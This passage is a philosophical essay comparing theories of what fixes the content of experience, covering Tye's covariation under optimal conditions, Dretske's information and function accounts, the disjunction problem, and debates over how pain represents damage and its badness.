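# What Fixes the Content of Experience: Covariation under Optimal Conditions or Teleological Function

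## Experience as representation and the limits of correlation

Representationalism about experience is the view that what an experience is like for the person having it depends on what it represents. On this view, seeing a ripe tomato differs from seeing a lime because one experience represents something red and the other something green. Many defenders also try to explain representation in physical terms. They hold that a brain state represents redness because it tracks redness, that is, because it stands in some physical relation to red things, roughly as the needle of a fuel gauge stands to the petrol in the tank. The best-known defenders of this combined view are the philosophers Michael Tye, Fred Dretske and William Lycan.

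Tye and Dretske disagree about which physical relation tracking is. Tye identifies it with causal covariation under optimal conditions, and Dretske with the biological function of indicating. Ruth Millikan's theory, which is about content in general, ties the content of a signal to what the signal's users need. The choice of relation affects which things can have experiences, because a relation that requires a history of natural selection excludes anything, living or artificial, that lacks one.

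### The ripe tomato

When someone looks at a ripe tomato in good light, there is something it is like for her to have that experience. Philosophers call this the experience's phenomenal character. The experience also represents a red, round thing at a certain place, and it may do so accurately or inaccurately. What the experience represents is its content. If a theory holds that this content determines the phenomenal character, the content can be called phenomenal content.

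Hallucination makes the connection between character and content look attractive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), one man sees a real tomato while another hallucinates a tomato just like it, and both have a red patch in their visual field. The redness the first man sees is the tomato's, but the second man has no tomato in front of him, and presumably nothing in his brain is red either. An older theory said the red thing was a mental object called a sense-datum, but physicalists, who hold that everything mental is physical, cannot accept such objects. Representationalists answer that the second man represents a red tomato that does not exist, much as a child can believe something about Santa Claus. On this view, both experiences represent something as red, but in the hallucination nothing has that property.

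Two further observations support the view. When a person looks at a tree and attends to her experience, the green of the leaves and the brown of the trunk seem to belong to the tree and not to the experience. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, trace this argument from "transparency" to Gilbert Harman. Tye adds that changing the colour an experience represents a tomato as having also changes the experience's phenomenal character. Frank Jackson makes the converse claim, that any change in phenomenal character brings a change in content. Jackson's is the claim a reduction needs, because content would not determine character if character could vary while content stayed the same. Both claims can be disputed. Blurred vision, for instance, seems to change what seeing is like without presenting the objects themselves as fuzzy, and representationalists have had to propose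 special contents for it.

### Why representing red is not enough

A person can represent redness without experiencing red. She can think about red with her eyes shut or hold a belief about red while asleep, and an early stage of her visual system can register red without her being aware of it. The word "red" written on a blackboard or sent in Morse code also represents red. If content alone determined phenomenal character, all of these representations would have the phenomenal character of seeing red. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore define representationalism broadly, as the view that every phenomenal property is identical with the property of representing a certain content, or of representing that content in a certain manner. Dretske and Tye both take the second option and hold that a single manner of representing distinguishes experiences from every other kind of representation.

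That manner has two parts. An experience must represent nonconceptually, which excludes the thought and the belief. For Dretske, nonconceptual contents are those of innate sensory representations, the ones a creature has before it learns anything. Tye gives no exact account, but some of his remarks suggest a test of recognition: a shopper can see a precise shade of red and yet be unable to pick out the same shade the next day, so she sees it without having a concept of it. The other requirement excludes the early visual stage. An experience must be available to the systems that form beliefs and guide action. Tye says that it must be "poised" to affect beliefs, desires and other conceptual states, while Dretske says that it must have the function of supplying information to conceptual systems. (The notion of function is thus already at work in Dretske's theory before he explains what any particular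 state represents.)

So neither philosopher thinks that tracking suffices for experience. A thermometer tracks temperature but feels nothing, and a representationalist can accept this because the thermometer has no beliefs or desires for its states to inform. A theory of tracking only has to specify which quality a state presents, such as red rather than green or warmth, given that the state meets the further conditions for experience.

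### From character to content, and from content to tracking

Given these conditions, the reduction has two steps. The first identifies the phenomenal character of seeing red with representing red in the right manner. The second identifies representing red with being in a physical brain state that tracks red, and identifies the manner with some functional or historical fact about that state. Most philosophers who take this route also hold that red is a physical property, such as a surface's disposition to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. If both steps succeed, the experience of the tomato is entirely physical.

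Bourget and Mendelovici suggest that the best reason to adopt tracking representationalism may be that it provides a general rule for saying which experience goes with which physical state. A theory of consciousness should provide such a rule, and they argue that it is hard even to imagine one that doesn't depend on what the states track. They doubt, however, that tracking representationalism provides the right rule in the end. The rule is only as good as the tracking relation it rests on, which is covariation under optimal conditions for Tye and the function of indicating for Dretske. Both relations are more complicated than one might expect because a simpler relation fails.

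### Carrying information

The simplest candidate is indication. One condition indicates another when it carries information about it through a reliable correlation, as smoke does about fire and the rings of a stump do about the age of the tree. On the simplest tracking theory, an inner state represents whatever it carries information about. Dretske did not hold so simple a theory, but he gave the exact account of information that one needs in order to state it. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that a thing s is F when

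P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first half of the definition requires the signal to leave no chance that s is not F, and the second requires that the receiver did not already know that s is F. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1.

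The probabilities must also rest on laws of nature. If one person's telephone rings, by pure coincidence, whenever a stranger across town dials a friend, the ringing carries no information about the stranger. Likewise, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even when both are at 22 degrees, because only a change in its own room would change the reading.

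A signal carries the information that s is F, in this sense, only if s is F. Dretske remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. A representation, however, can be wrong, as when a map shows a lake where there is none or an experience presents a white wall as red. An inner state misrepresents when it occurs in the absence of what it represents, and any theory that simply equates representing with carrying information will have trouble accounting for misrepresentation.

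### A white wall under a red lamp

Suppose that someone's visual system is in state S when things look red to her, and that S occurs 100 times. A red surface in white light causes it 90 times, and a white surface under a red lamp causes it the other 10 times. Most people would say that S represents red and that she misperceives the white surfaces, but we would reach a different conclusion if we went by the correlations alone.

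| What S might represent | Occasions on which it is present | Errors, if this is the content |
|---|---|---|
| a red surface | 90 | 10 |
| a white surface | 10 | 90 |
| a red surface in white light or a white surface in red light | 100 | 0 |

The probability of a red surface given S is 0.9, so by Dretske's definition S does not carry the information that the surface is red. Of the three candidates, only the disjunction, the "either-or" condition in the last row, has a probability of 1 given S. If S represents what it carries information about, it represents the disjunction, so it was correct all 100 times and her experience of the white wall as red was not an illusion.

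This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). Any other cause of S, such as a drug, an electrode or a blow to the head, also joins the disjunction, so each apparent error counts as a correct representation of something stranger. For representationalists, the result is worse than an odd theory of error, because they also take content to determine what the experience is like, and nothing about how a tomato looks suggests the quality of being either red in white light or white in red light.

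One could reply that a probability of 1 is too much to require. Suppes made this his central objection in *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske's book, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan. If the threshold is 0.9, S does carry the information that the surface is red, and the other 10 occurrences are errors. But the only reason to prefer 0.9 is that it gives the answer one had already decided on. At 0.95, S would not carry that information. It would not carry it at 0.9 either if the same woman took a job in a theatre with coloured lamps and only 80 of the next 100 occurrences came from red surfaces, even though things would look to her just as they did before.

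Dretske had more general reasons for rejecting any threshold below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and that 90 of the 100 surfaces are also within arm's reach, independently of their colour. Then S carries the information that the surface is red and the information that it is near, but not the information that it is red and near, which has a probability of only 0.81. Information can also be lost in transmission. If a later brain state is as good a sign of S as S is of red, it may indicate red with a probability of only 0.81, even though every link in the chain met the threshold. A threshold below 1 also breaks the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that the ball is red, so it is odd to say she has the information that it is.

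These arguments can be disputed, since a notion of information that suits a theory of knowledge need not suit a theory of perception. I think a simpler point is decisive. Lowering the threshold allows red to qualify, but the disjunction still qualifies too, because its probability is 1 and it therefore passes every threshold that red passes.

One might instead say that S represents the single condition with which it correlates best. If "best" means most probable given S, then S again represents the disjunction. If "best" also covers how reliably the condition causes S, then good light becomes part of what S represents, because nearby red surfaces in good light almost always cause S, while red surfaces in dim light often don't. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, adds that no single level of correlation could work for every state, because some things, such as temperature, are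 much easier to judge than others, such as anger. Setting the level separately for each state would be circular, because the theorist would first have to know what the state represents.

Dretske handled unreliable signals by keeping the probability at 1 and holding the background fixed. A voltmeter carries information about voltage on the assumption that its spring has not gone slack, and he called such assumptions channel conditions. In the example, if white light is the channel condition, red surfaces cause all 90 occurrences of S, and S carries the information that the surface is red. If the red lamp is the channel condition, white surfaces cause all 10 occurrences of S, and S carries the information that the surface is white. Both calculations are correct, and the frequencies give no reason to choose one channel condition over the other. Ryder points out that the right choice seems to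 vary with the content, since one needs good light to recognise a tuba and darkness to recognise a star. Tye's appeal to optimal conditions faces the same difficulty.

Correlation also gives S too many contents even when nobody makes a mistake. Every red surface is coloured, so a state that guarantees a red surface also guarantees a coloured one. Similar light reached the eye on all 100 occasions, since a white wall under a red lamp reflects long-wave light as a tomato does in daylight. The probability of that light given S is therefore 1, without any need for a disjunction. Yet the experience seems to present the colour of a distant surface rather than the state of the light at the eye. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

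### A learning period, and laws that depend on other laws

In his 1981 book, Dretske proposed that learning fixes a state's content. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave it the function of carrying that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns functions to brain states, but training can do something similar. Adults show a child birds and other animals, and correct her until some structure in her brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has occurred without a bird, and she has made a mistake. Similarly, the child would have acquired S among red things in daylight, so the occurrences of S that the red lamp later causes would be errors.

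The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts Fodor's objection that no principled line separates learning from having learned. Fodor also had a deeper objection. If someone had switched on the red lamp the day before the training ended, a white wall would have produced S then, just as it does now. The training therefore produced a sensitivity to red surfaces in white light or white surfaces in red light, and the lamp was absent from the lessons only by accident. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about red doesn't solve the problem, because that intention has content of its own, and a theory that relies on it assumes what it set out to explain.

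The learning period is also hard to extend to experience. Dretske offered it as an account of concepts and beliefs, and he supposed that a two-year-old sees about as well as an adult, with experiences just as rich, before she has learned to classify much of what she sees. If he is right, the content of her colour experience cannot depend on that learning. It has to come from something earlier, which may be why Dretske later turned to evolution.

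Fodor's own proposal dispenses with history. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, which he published in 1987 and later refined, a state represents red if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that red things cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because red things do, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that to break the law about red things would be to break the other laws at once.

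The last condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell causes salivation only because food did so earlier. On the surface, the theory gives the desired answer in the lamp example, because the errors depend on the correct cases and not the other way round. White walls under red lamps cause S because they look the way red things look. If red things stopped causing S, the walls would stop too, but red things would still cause S even if red lamps didn't change how walls look.

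The standard objection concerns causes that bypass perception. An electrode in the right place would produce S even if red surfaces could not, so its power to produce S does not depend on theirs, and the second condition fails. Fodor replied that his conditions were sufficient for content, not necessary, so the theory does not cover such cases. Ryder observes that it may then cover no cases at all, since an electrode or a drug could presumably trigger almost any brain state. Mariano argues separately in *Double Disjunctivitis* that two ordinary properties can each be lawfully connected to the same simple symbol, so the disjunction problem returns.

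The light at the eye is a harder problem for a theory of experience than the electrode. If that light no longer caused S, red surfaces would no longer cause it either. But if red surfaces came to reflect light differently, the light they used to reflect would still cause S. Fodor's conditions therefore imply that S represents a kind of light rather than a surface colour. For thoughts, Fodor answered that almost any stimulation can prompt the thought of a tuba, including a report in a foreign language, and that an open-ended list of stimulations cannot be part of a law. As Ryder notes, this answer does not apply to perceptual states when the wiring of the senses fixes their causes in advance, and colour experience looks like such a case.

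### Four tests for a tracking relation

Judging by the failures of simple correlation and its early repairs, a better relation has to pass four tests. If it fails any of them, it will not support the second step of the reduction.

1. Determinacy: the relation must give an inner state one content, and not leave red surfaces, coloured surfaces and light at the eye all equally eligible.
2. Error: it must be possible for the state to occur when what it represents is absent.
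3. Independence from content: one must be able to say what the relation is without mentioning what the state means, what a teacher had in mind, or which circumstances are good for perceiving the very thing that the state represents.
4. Fit: the content must be one that could plausibly settle what the experience is like, so that a state in which things look red represents red and not some disjunction.

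These can conflict. An account can easily allow for error by stipulating that the red lamp does not count, but the stipulation then needs a reason that passes the test of independence. An account can also secure a single content by settling on the light at the eye, though this makes the fit somewhat worse.

A more demanding test of fit requires the pattern of similarities among experiences to match the pattern among the properties they track. Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, argues that the patterns often don't match. For example, doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain, while the pain rises in proportion to the firing rates of neurons in many areas of the cortex. Pautz directs this argument at both covariation under optimal conditions and biological function. If it succeeds, it counts against both, as does any objection to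 tracking as such, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

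## Tye's definition: covariation under optimal conditions

Tye keeps the idea that a state represents what it correlates with, but the correlation that matters to him is the one that would hold in good circumstances. In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), he holds that a state S of a creature represents that P just in case the following would be true if optimal conditions obtained:

1. S would occur in the creature only if P were the case.
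2. S would occur in the creature if P were the case.
3. S would occur in the creature because P was the case.

Bourget and Mendelovici quote a wording in which the first two clauses form a single "if and only if". Optimal conditions are, roughly, those in which the creature's senses work as they should. Suppose that white light is optimal for seeing colours and red light is not. Tye must justify this assumption without relying on what S represents, but we can see how the clauses work without that justification.

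### What each part excludes

The definition concerns what would happen in optimal conditions, whether or not they ever occur. The cause of S on a particular occasion therefore doesn't settle what S represents. White surfaces may cause most occurrences of S in a stagehand who works under red lamps, but they would not cause it in white light, so S does not represent white. S would have a content even in someone who had spent her whole life under red lamps, as long as red surfaces would cause S in her if the light were white. Unlike Dretske's 1981 proposal, which relied on a learning period, the definition doesn't refer to history, although the account of optimal conditions may.

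The "only if" clause excludes contents that are too narrow. Ripe tomatoes cause S in good light, but so do fire engines. S can therefore occur without a tomato, so it does not represent tomatoes.

Contents that are too broad fail the "if" clause. If S represented surfaces merely as coloured, it would have to occur whenever a coloured surface was present, and a lime in good light does not produce it. (A red surface behind the perceiver's back doesn't produce it either, so optimal conditions must include her facing the surface with her eyes open.)

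That leaves conditions that accompany S perfectly without causing it. Suppose a part of the visual cortex uses more oxygen whenever S occurs, and at no other time. The first two clauses would then allow S to represent a rise in oxygen use. The "because" clause excludes this, since the rise is an effect of S.

The same clause has to exclude the disjunction from the red-lamp example. In white light, a surface is "red in white light or white in red light" exactly when it is red, so the first two clauses do not distinguish the two contents. Gray (2019) reports Tye's 1995 answer in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*. S may occur whenever either of two properties is present, but each time, one property or the other causes it. The disjunction causes nothing, so S never occurs because of the disjunction.

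This answer fits awkwardly with Tye's own account of colour, which identifies red with a way of reflecting light. Tomatoes, strawberries and raspberries all reflect light differently, as Byrne (2002) points out in *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap*, so red has to be a type that covers many different reflectances. If only the specific members of a disjunction can be causes, one might conclude that the tomato's specific reflectance causes S and that its redness does not. Tye could reply that red is a single general property, which the tomato has by having its specific reflectance, while the disjunction merely lists two unrelated situations. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the "because" clause depend on a prior view about which properties are genuine and which are only lists.

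### Error under the red lamp

On Tye's definition, the content of S in the earlier example depends on what would cause S in white light, not on how often each cause occurred. A red surface would cause S in white light, so S represents red on all 100 occasions. On the 10 occasions when the red lamp lit a white wall, S misrepresented the wall as red.

This definition uses no threshold. If the woman takes the job in the theatre, S still represents red, but she makes more mistakes. Drugs, electrodes and blows to the head do not add to the content either, as long as none of them is part of optimal conditions.

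The definition also helps to exclude the light at the eye, which was similar on all 100 occasions, as what S represents. If optimal conditions include daylight in general, S does not covary with any one kind of light. A tomato looks much the same colour at noon and near sunset, although it sends different light to the eye, because the visual system adjusts for the illumination. Conversely, a white object in dim light and a black object in bright light can send the same light to the eye and yet look different. Byrne notes that this constancy is one of Tye's reasons for identifying colours with ways of reflecting light. A more complicated candidate remains, which is the whole set of patterns of light across the eye that produce S in daylight. To exclude it, Tye would again have to say that such a set is only a list.

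This explanation of error allows a state to misrepresent only when conditions are not optimal, but some errors seem to occur in perfectly good light. People with normal colour vision disagree about which sample is a pure green, neither yellowish nor bluish. Suppose a paint chip looks pure green to one person and slightly bluish to another. Since Tye holds that a difference in what the experiences are like is a difference in what they represent, Byrne concludes that Tye must accept that many people misperceive exact shades. Byrne compares these people to thermometers with slightly different calibrations. If one reads 69 degrees Fahrenheit and another in the same room reads 70, at least one is wrong, even if neither has any other means of measuring the temperature.

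The comparison shows that an undetectable error is still an error, but it assumes that the first thermometer's state means 69 degrees. By Tye's definition, if 70 degrees regularly causes that state in that thermometer under optimal conditions, the state means 70, and the thermometer is right. The same reasoning makes both people right about the paint chip, and it gives their experiences the same content even though the chip looks different to each of them. To avoid this, Tye would have to count correct calibration among the optimal conditions, and it is hard to define correct calibration without mentioning what the state represents.

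### Stampe's fidelity conditions

The philosopher Dennis Stampe had already used good conditions to fix content in 1977. On his account, a representation represents whatever would cause it if certain "fidelity conditions" held, even if something else actually caused it. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents its age. But a drought may prevent a ring from forming, and the stump then misrepresents the age. The fidelity conditions for a tree therefore include the absence of drought. For a speaker, they include knowing the language and not intending to deceive.

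Stampe insisted on causation to explain how a representation can be about one individual, which is a separate problem from disjunctions. Photographs of the identical twins Judy and Trudy may look exactly alike, and only their causes make one a photograph of Judy and the other a photograph of Trudy. Tye instead uses causation to select one property.

Fodor objected that Stampe had no principled way to decide which influences on tree rings were abnormal, such as droughts, which can remove a ring, or wood-boring insects, which might leave marks that resemble one. Stampe thought that specifying fidelity conditions would require mentioning the function of the mechanism that produces the representation. If he was right, even a theory that defines content by covariation needs a notion of function.

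### Pain and its badness

Tye, in *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, argues that a pain represents tissue damage at some place in the body. Differences between pains are differences in the damage they represent. A twinge represents mild, brief damage, a throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder, and an ache represents a region inside the body with no sharp boundary. Pains can also misrepresent the body. During a heart attack, someone may feel pain in a healthy left arm, and a person who has lost a leg may feel pain where the leg used to be.

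Damage alone does not seem to account for how unpleasant pain is. Surgeons once treated severe chronic pain by cutting connections in the frontal lobes, and many patients said afterwards that they still had the pain but no longer minded it. In *Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain* (2011), Brian Cutter and Tye therefore added to what pain represents. In their view, a pain represents that a disturbance of a certain physical type is occurring at a certain place and that it is bad for the subject to some degree. The first part is meant to account for pain's sensory features, such as its location and volume, and the second for its painfulness.

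Cutter and Tye explain the badness that pain tracks in physical terms. On their account, a disturbance is bad for someone to the extent that it is apt to harm her, and harming a creature means hindering it or one of its parts from performing its functions. They also repeat Tye's definition with all its clauses, so they are committed to the view that, under optimal conditions, a pain of a given unpleasantness occurs if and only if, and because, a disturbance is apt to do a corresponding degree of harm.

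Manolo Martinez, in *Tye's new take on pain*, objects that this theory cannot account for asymbolia, a condition in which people feel the sensory side of pain but little or none of its painfulness. He imagines Fred, a patient with asymbolia caused by morphine. If Cutter and Tye are right, Fred's experience correctly represents a bodily disturbance but represents it as much less bad than it is. Martinez reasons that Fred must then be in optimal conditions for detecting the disturbance but poor conditions for detecting its badness. Yet the optimal conditions for detecting each appear to be the same. For Cutter and Tye, they are the conditions for which natural selection designed the pain system, and in those conditions cuts were generally harmful, even if a surgeon's cut may help a patient today.

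One step in this argument does not follow. Optimal conditions fix what a state represents, but the state can then be accurate in any conditions. A fuel gauge jammed at the halfway mark is still correct when the tank is half full. Likewise, Fred's experience could be accurate about the disturbance even though morphine has put his whole pain system in poor conditions.

The objection can survive this correction. Suppose Fred's pain system contains one state that represents the disturbance and another that represents its badness, and that morphine suppresses only the second. Something must explain why their contents differ. If disturbances of that type were always harmful in the conditions in which pain evolved, then under optimal conditions each state would occur if and only if there was a disturbance, and also if and only if there was something bad. The first two clauses of Tye's definition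 therefore cannot distinguish the two contents, and only the third could.

One could avoid the problem by denying that asymbolia takes away painfulness and leaves the sensation. Colin Klein, who holds that pains are commands to protect the body and represent nothing, rejects this usual description. Tye can't easily do the same, because he cites the patients who no longer minded their pain as evidence that the sensation can occur without the painfulness.

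### What makes the detector beep

Pautz, in a reply to Martinez, argues that the third clause cannot do this. He imagines someone with a mild pain caused by a small lesion of a type that usually does slight harm. But on this occasion dangerous bacteria are present, so the lesion is likely to cause serious harm. The pain is just as mild, because the nervous system responds to the lesion and not to the harm it is likely to cause. The pain would also be the same if the lesion happened to be harmless.

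Pautz concludes that the usual harmfulness of such lesions explains why the species evolved a system that responds to them, but the lesion alone explains why the system responds now. He gives the example of a fruit that always contains one chemical and usually also contains a poison. A species might evolve to spit out anything with the first chemical because the fruit is so often poisonous. But an animal spits out a particular piece because of the first chemical, and it would have spat out a harmless piece too. Tye's definition concerns why a state occurs on a particular occasion, so the animal's state represents the chemical and not the danger.

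Martinez suggested, on Tye's behalf, that optimal conditions could be limited to those in which an occurrence of the state helps to explain why natural selection favoured it. The cases of the harmless piece of fruit and the harmless lesion would then fall outside optimal conditions, so they would not count against the theory.

Pautz replied with the example of a simple light detector. Suppose that all red things happen to be radioactive, and that someone builds the detector to beep in front of red things in order to protect people from radiation. We can even stipulate that it is in its design conditions only when the red thing is radioactive. When the detector beeps in front of something red and radioactive, it would still have beeped if the thing had been red but not radioactive, which is good evidence that it beeped because the thing was red. The case without radioactivity lies outside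 the design conditions, but calling it abnormal doesn't make it irrelevant, because whether one thing happened because of another depends on what would have happened otherwise.

To apply this test to colours correctly, one must take away a surface's redness and let the light it reflects change too, because a red surface affects the eye through that light. S then does not occur. If one took away the red surface but kept the light the same, S would still occur, and one might wrongly infer that S never occurs because of red surfaces. Radioactivity has no comparable influence on the detector, and a lesion's tendency to cause harm later has no obvious influence on the nerves that respond to it now.

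Cutter and Tye could reply that aptness to harm is a tendency of all lesions of a given type, so a lesion keeps it even when, by luck, it does no damage. Pautz could not then remove the aptness and leave the lesion. But the aptness would then be a fact about what other lesions mostly do, and it is difficult to see how such a fact could make a nerve fire in someone's finger. Pautz also doubts whether a theory of representation should rely on explanation at all, since what counts as a good explanation depends partly on people's interests and background knowledge. Tye can answer this doubt by reading "because" as "caused by", but the example of the radioactive objects suggests that badness would not satisfy the clause on that reading.

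Martinez conceded the point about the detector. He thought the problem arose only for the 2011 paper, since Tye had earlier written simply that experiences causally correlate with features under optimal conditions. But Tye's 2000 definition already contains the "because" clause, and he could not easily drop it. Without it, nothing would exclude the rise in oxygen use or the disjunction of red in white light and white in red light.

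The repair also makes optimal conditions harder to define. An animal that tastes a harmless piece of the fruit would have to be in poor conditions, even if it is healthy and its surroundings are ordinary. It also does not exclude every troublesome case. When bacteria make the small lesion very dangerous, avoiding further injury still helps the animal survive, so the conditions could count as optimal although the harm is far from slight.

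### A rival for the damage

Gray accepts Cutter and Tye's definition for the sake of argument but contends that it often gives pain a different content from the one they propose. If someone holds a candle to your forearm, the pain begins before any damage occurs. The receptors that trigger it, called nociceptors, respond directly to very intense heat or pressure. In such cases, the pain occurs if and only if something extremely intense is acting on the body, and occurs because of it, so by the definition that is what the pain represents. Representing this is also useful, because you can still move your arm away before it is damaged.

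Pain after an injury seems to support the view that pain represents damage, but Gray can explain much of it differently. When someone sprains an ankle, chemicals released in the injured tissue make the nociceptors more sensitive, so previously harmless pressure now activates them. The ankle hurts when she puts weight on it because that pressure has become too intense for it. Gray treats some continuous pain as a side effect of the body's repairs. This is less convincing, because constant soreness also keeps people from using an injured limb.

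The activity of the nociceptors fits the definition at least as well as the intensity of the stimulus does. Gray sets this activity aside partly because it protects the person, so it is hard to see how it could be bad for her. That may be a good reason to prefer stimulus intensity as the content, but it doesn't come from the definition. Someone who reasons this way chooses the content by considering what pain is like and then looks for a physical relation that agrees, whereas the relation was supposed to determine the content by itself.

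### What Tye kept and what he gave up

Tye no longer believes that consciousness is physical. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) starts from the claim that someone can be borderline tall but not borderline conscious. It may be unclear whether a patient in a dentist's chair feels pain or only pressure, but she definitely feels something. Every plausible physical candidate for consciousness, such as a pattern of firing in the brain or a way of processing information, does have borderline cases, so he concludes that consciousness is none of them. He also finds it incredible that something non-physical suddenly appeared during evolution, so he holds that the essential ingredient of consciousness, which he calls "consciousness*", was always present in the smallest constituents of matter.

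This ingredient does not come in different kinds, and an electron does not experience red. A brain state acquires the ingredient when it enters what psychologists call the global workspace, which makes its content available to the systems for reasoning, memory, planning and speech. Tye's older requirement that an experience be "poised" was similar, but he treated being poised as part of what it is to be an experience. On the new theory, entering the workspace is only the condition under which the ingredient passes from the parts of the brain to the whole state.

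Tye keeps representationalism nearly intact. He still holds that experience is transparent and that the properties an experience represents determine what it is like. An experience of red is a conscious* state that represents red, and an experience of thirst is one that represents dryness in the mouth and throat. He also uses representation in a new way, to explain cases where it is unclear what someone is feeling. In these cases, he says, it is unclear what her experience represents, not whether she has one.

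The essay does not explain how a state comes to represent red. Tye mentions neither covariation nor optimal conditions, and he neither repeats nor withdraws his 2000 definition. That definition is compatible with his new position, and its vagueness may even help him, because what a state represents could be unsettled when conditions are only borderline optimal. He could therefore still use the definition to explain why an experience presents red rather than green, but it would no longer help to show that the experience is entirely physical.

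## What makes conditions optimal

The red-lamp example depends on the assumption that white light is optimal for seeing colours and red light is not. The obvious reason to assume this is that people see colours correctly in white light and misperceive them under a red lamp. An experience of colour is correct only if the surface has the colour that the experience represents, so this reason relies on facts about what experiences represent, which Tye's definition was supposed to explain.

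### The circularity objection

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. On Tye's definition, what S represents depends on which conditions are optimal.
2. Suppose that optimal conditions are those in which S represents correctly, so that S occurs in them only when what it represents is present.
3. Which conditions these are then depends on what S represents.
4. The definition therefore explains the content of S by the content of S, and does not reduce that content to anything physical.

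A definition with this defect accepts wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose someone proposes that S represents white, and a theatre has red lamps and only white and black surfaces. Only the white surfaces cause S there, so if S represents white, it is always accurate. The theatre's conditions therefore count as optimal, and the definition confirms the proposal. If someone proposes instead that S represents red, daylight counts as optimal and the definition confirms that too.

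Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that if a grey cat once makes someone think "dog", that cat reliably has this effect in at least one situation, the one the person was in. A theorist who may choose the conditions freely can therefore make any mistake count as a reliable response.

Tye's definition could still be true, since S may represent whatever it covaries with in the conditions where it is accurate. But a reduction has to describe those conditions without mentioning accuracy. The three obvious ways to do this appeal to how common the conditions are, how well the creature does in them, and what natural selection shaped its senses to do.

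### Usual conditions

Optimal conditions might be the usual ones. This definition avoids circularity, because one can count how often a kind of lighting occurs without knowing what anyone's experiences represent.

However, the usual conditions change when people move or change jobs. Suppose the woman with the job in the theatre is awake for 112 hours a week. If she works 40 hours under red lamps, she spends most of her waking life in ordinary light, and S represents red. If she starts working 60 hours a week, red light becomes the usual condition. Both red and white surfaces cause S in that light, so S now represents something they share, such as reflecting a lot of long-wave light. As a representationalist, Tye would have to say that tomatoes began to look different to her once she worked more than 56 hours a week, even if nothing had changed in her eyes or brain.

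One could instead count over her whole life or over the lives of all human beings. These counts give different answers for some people, and frequency alone gives no reason to prefer one count to another.

The usual conditions may also be bad ones. Tye thinks it reasonable to assume that, other things being equal, colour experiences are accurate in normal viewing conditions. Polger, in *True Colors*, objects that if colours are physical properties of surfaces, as Tye thinks, people may rarely or never be right about the particular colour of a particular thing. Tye can dispute this, but if "optimal" meant "usual", he would not need to, because a colour experience would automatically represent whatever regularly caused it in normal conditions. A definition of content should not settle in advance whether people usually see colours correctly. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation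 and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises the same worry about tracking theories in general. Objects might have no colours at all, and colour experiences would then be wrong in the same way every time.

Cummins's story against Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence also counts against the view that optimal conditions are the usual ones. The children of a tribe learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. Only shrews have ever caused the relevant state in her, yet Cummins holds that the state represents mice and is mistaken each time a shrew causes it. The example concerns a concept and draws on the tribe's purpose in training her, so it does not carry over directly to experience, but it does show that what usually causes a state can differ from what the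 state is for.

### Conditions in which a creature does well

Optimal conditions might instead be those in which the creature does well, meaning that it finds food, avoids injury and meets its needs. A biologist could establish this without asking what the creature's inner states represent. Another advantage of this proposal is that it applies even to a creature without an evolutionary history, since such a creature can also do well or badly.

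Jeff Speaks replies that a creature might flourish just as well with its colour states switched. For example, an animal with two colour states, S and T, might eat red berries, which are ripe, and leave green ones, which are not. The two rows below show two ways its eyes, brain and muscles could be connected.

| Arrangement | Red berries cause | Green berries cause | The animal eats when it is in | Ripe berries eaten per day |
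|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | T | S | 10 |
| B | T | S | T | 10 |

The animal does equally well under either arrangement. S represents red if the conditions of A are optimal, and green if those of B are. The number of berries eaten gives no reason to choose between them, so it leaves the content of S indeterminate. For a representationalist, what it is like for the animal to see a ripe berry would also be indeterminate.

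The animal's actual wiring does not settle which conditions are optimal. If its nerves are connected as in A, we could count only the conditions in which it does well with those nerves. But any wiring it had would then count as correct, so if a fault before birth had crossed two bundles of nerves, the crossing could not make it misperceive colours. This approach also does not rule out a switch from outside. Lenses that exchanged red and green light would make the animal choose the wrong berries at first, but it might learn to eat when it was in T, and it would then do as well as before with the same connections between eye and brain.

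Small differences in welfare would not help much either. Suppose that being in S uses slightly less energy than being in T, and that the animal spends more time looking at red things than at green ones. Arrangement A would be marginally better for the animal, so S would represent red. But the content of a colour experience would then depend on a tiny difference in energy use, and S would switch to representing green if the animal began to spend more time looking at green things than at red ones.

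A more promising repair requires the animal to do well because its colour states are accurate. But if S represents red in A and green in B, both arrangements still meet this requirement. Excluding B requires saying which colour S really represents, which makes the account circular again.

Speaks's objection is therefore a dilemma. If a theorist specifies optimal conditions by appeal to what the states represent, her definition of content is circular. If she specifies them by something independent of content, such as the creature's welfare, conditions that would give the states different contents may satisfy the specification equally well, which would leave content indeterminate. To escape, she has to find a fact that can be stated without mentioning content and that favours one set of conditions over the others.

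The second half of the dilemma is less general than the first. Speaks's case shows that we cannot choose A over B on the basis of the animal's welfare, but we might be able to on the basis of its history. If its ancestors' nerves were connected as in A, and they survived because of what those connections did, then we have a reason to count A as optimal that doesn't apply to B, even though B would have served them just as well.

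### Pointing and listing

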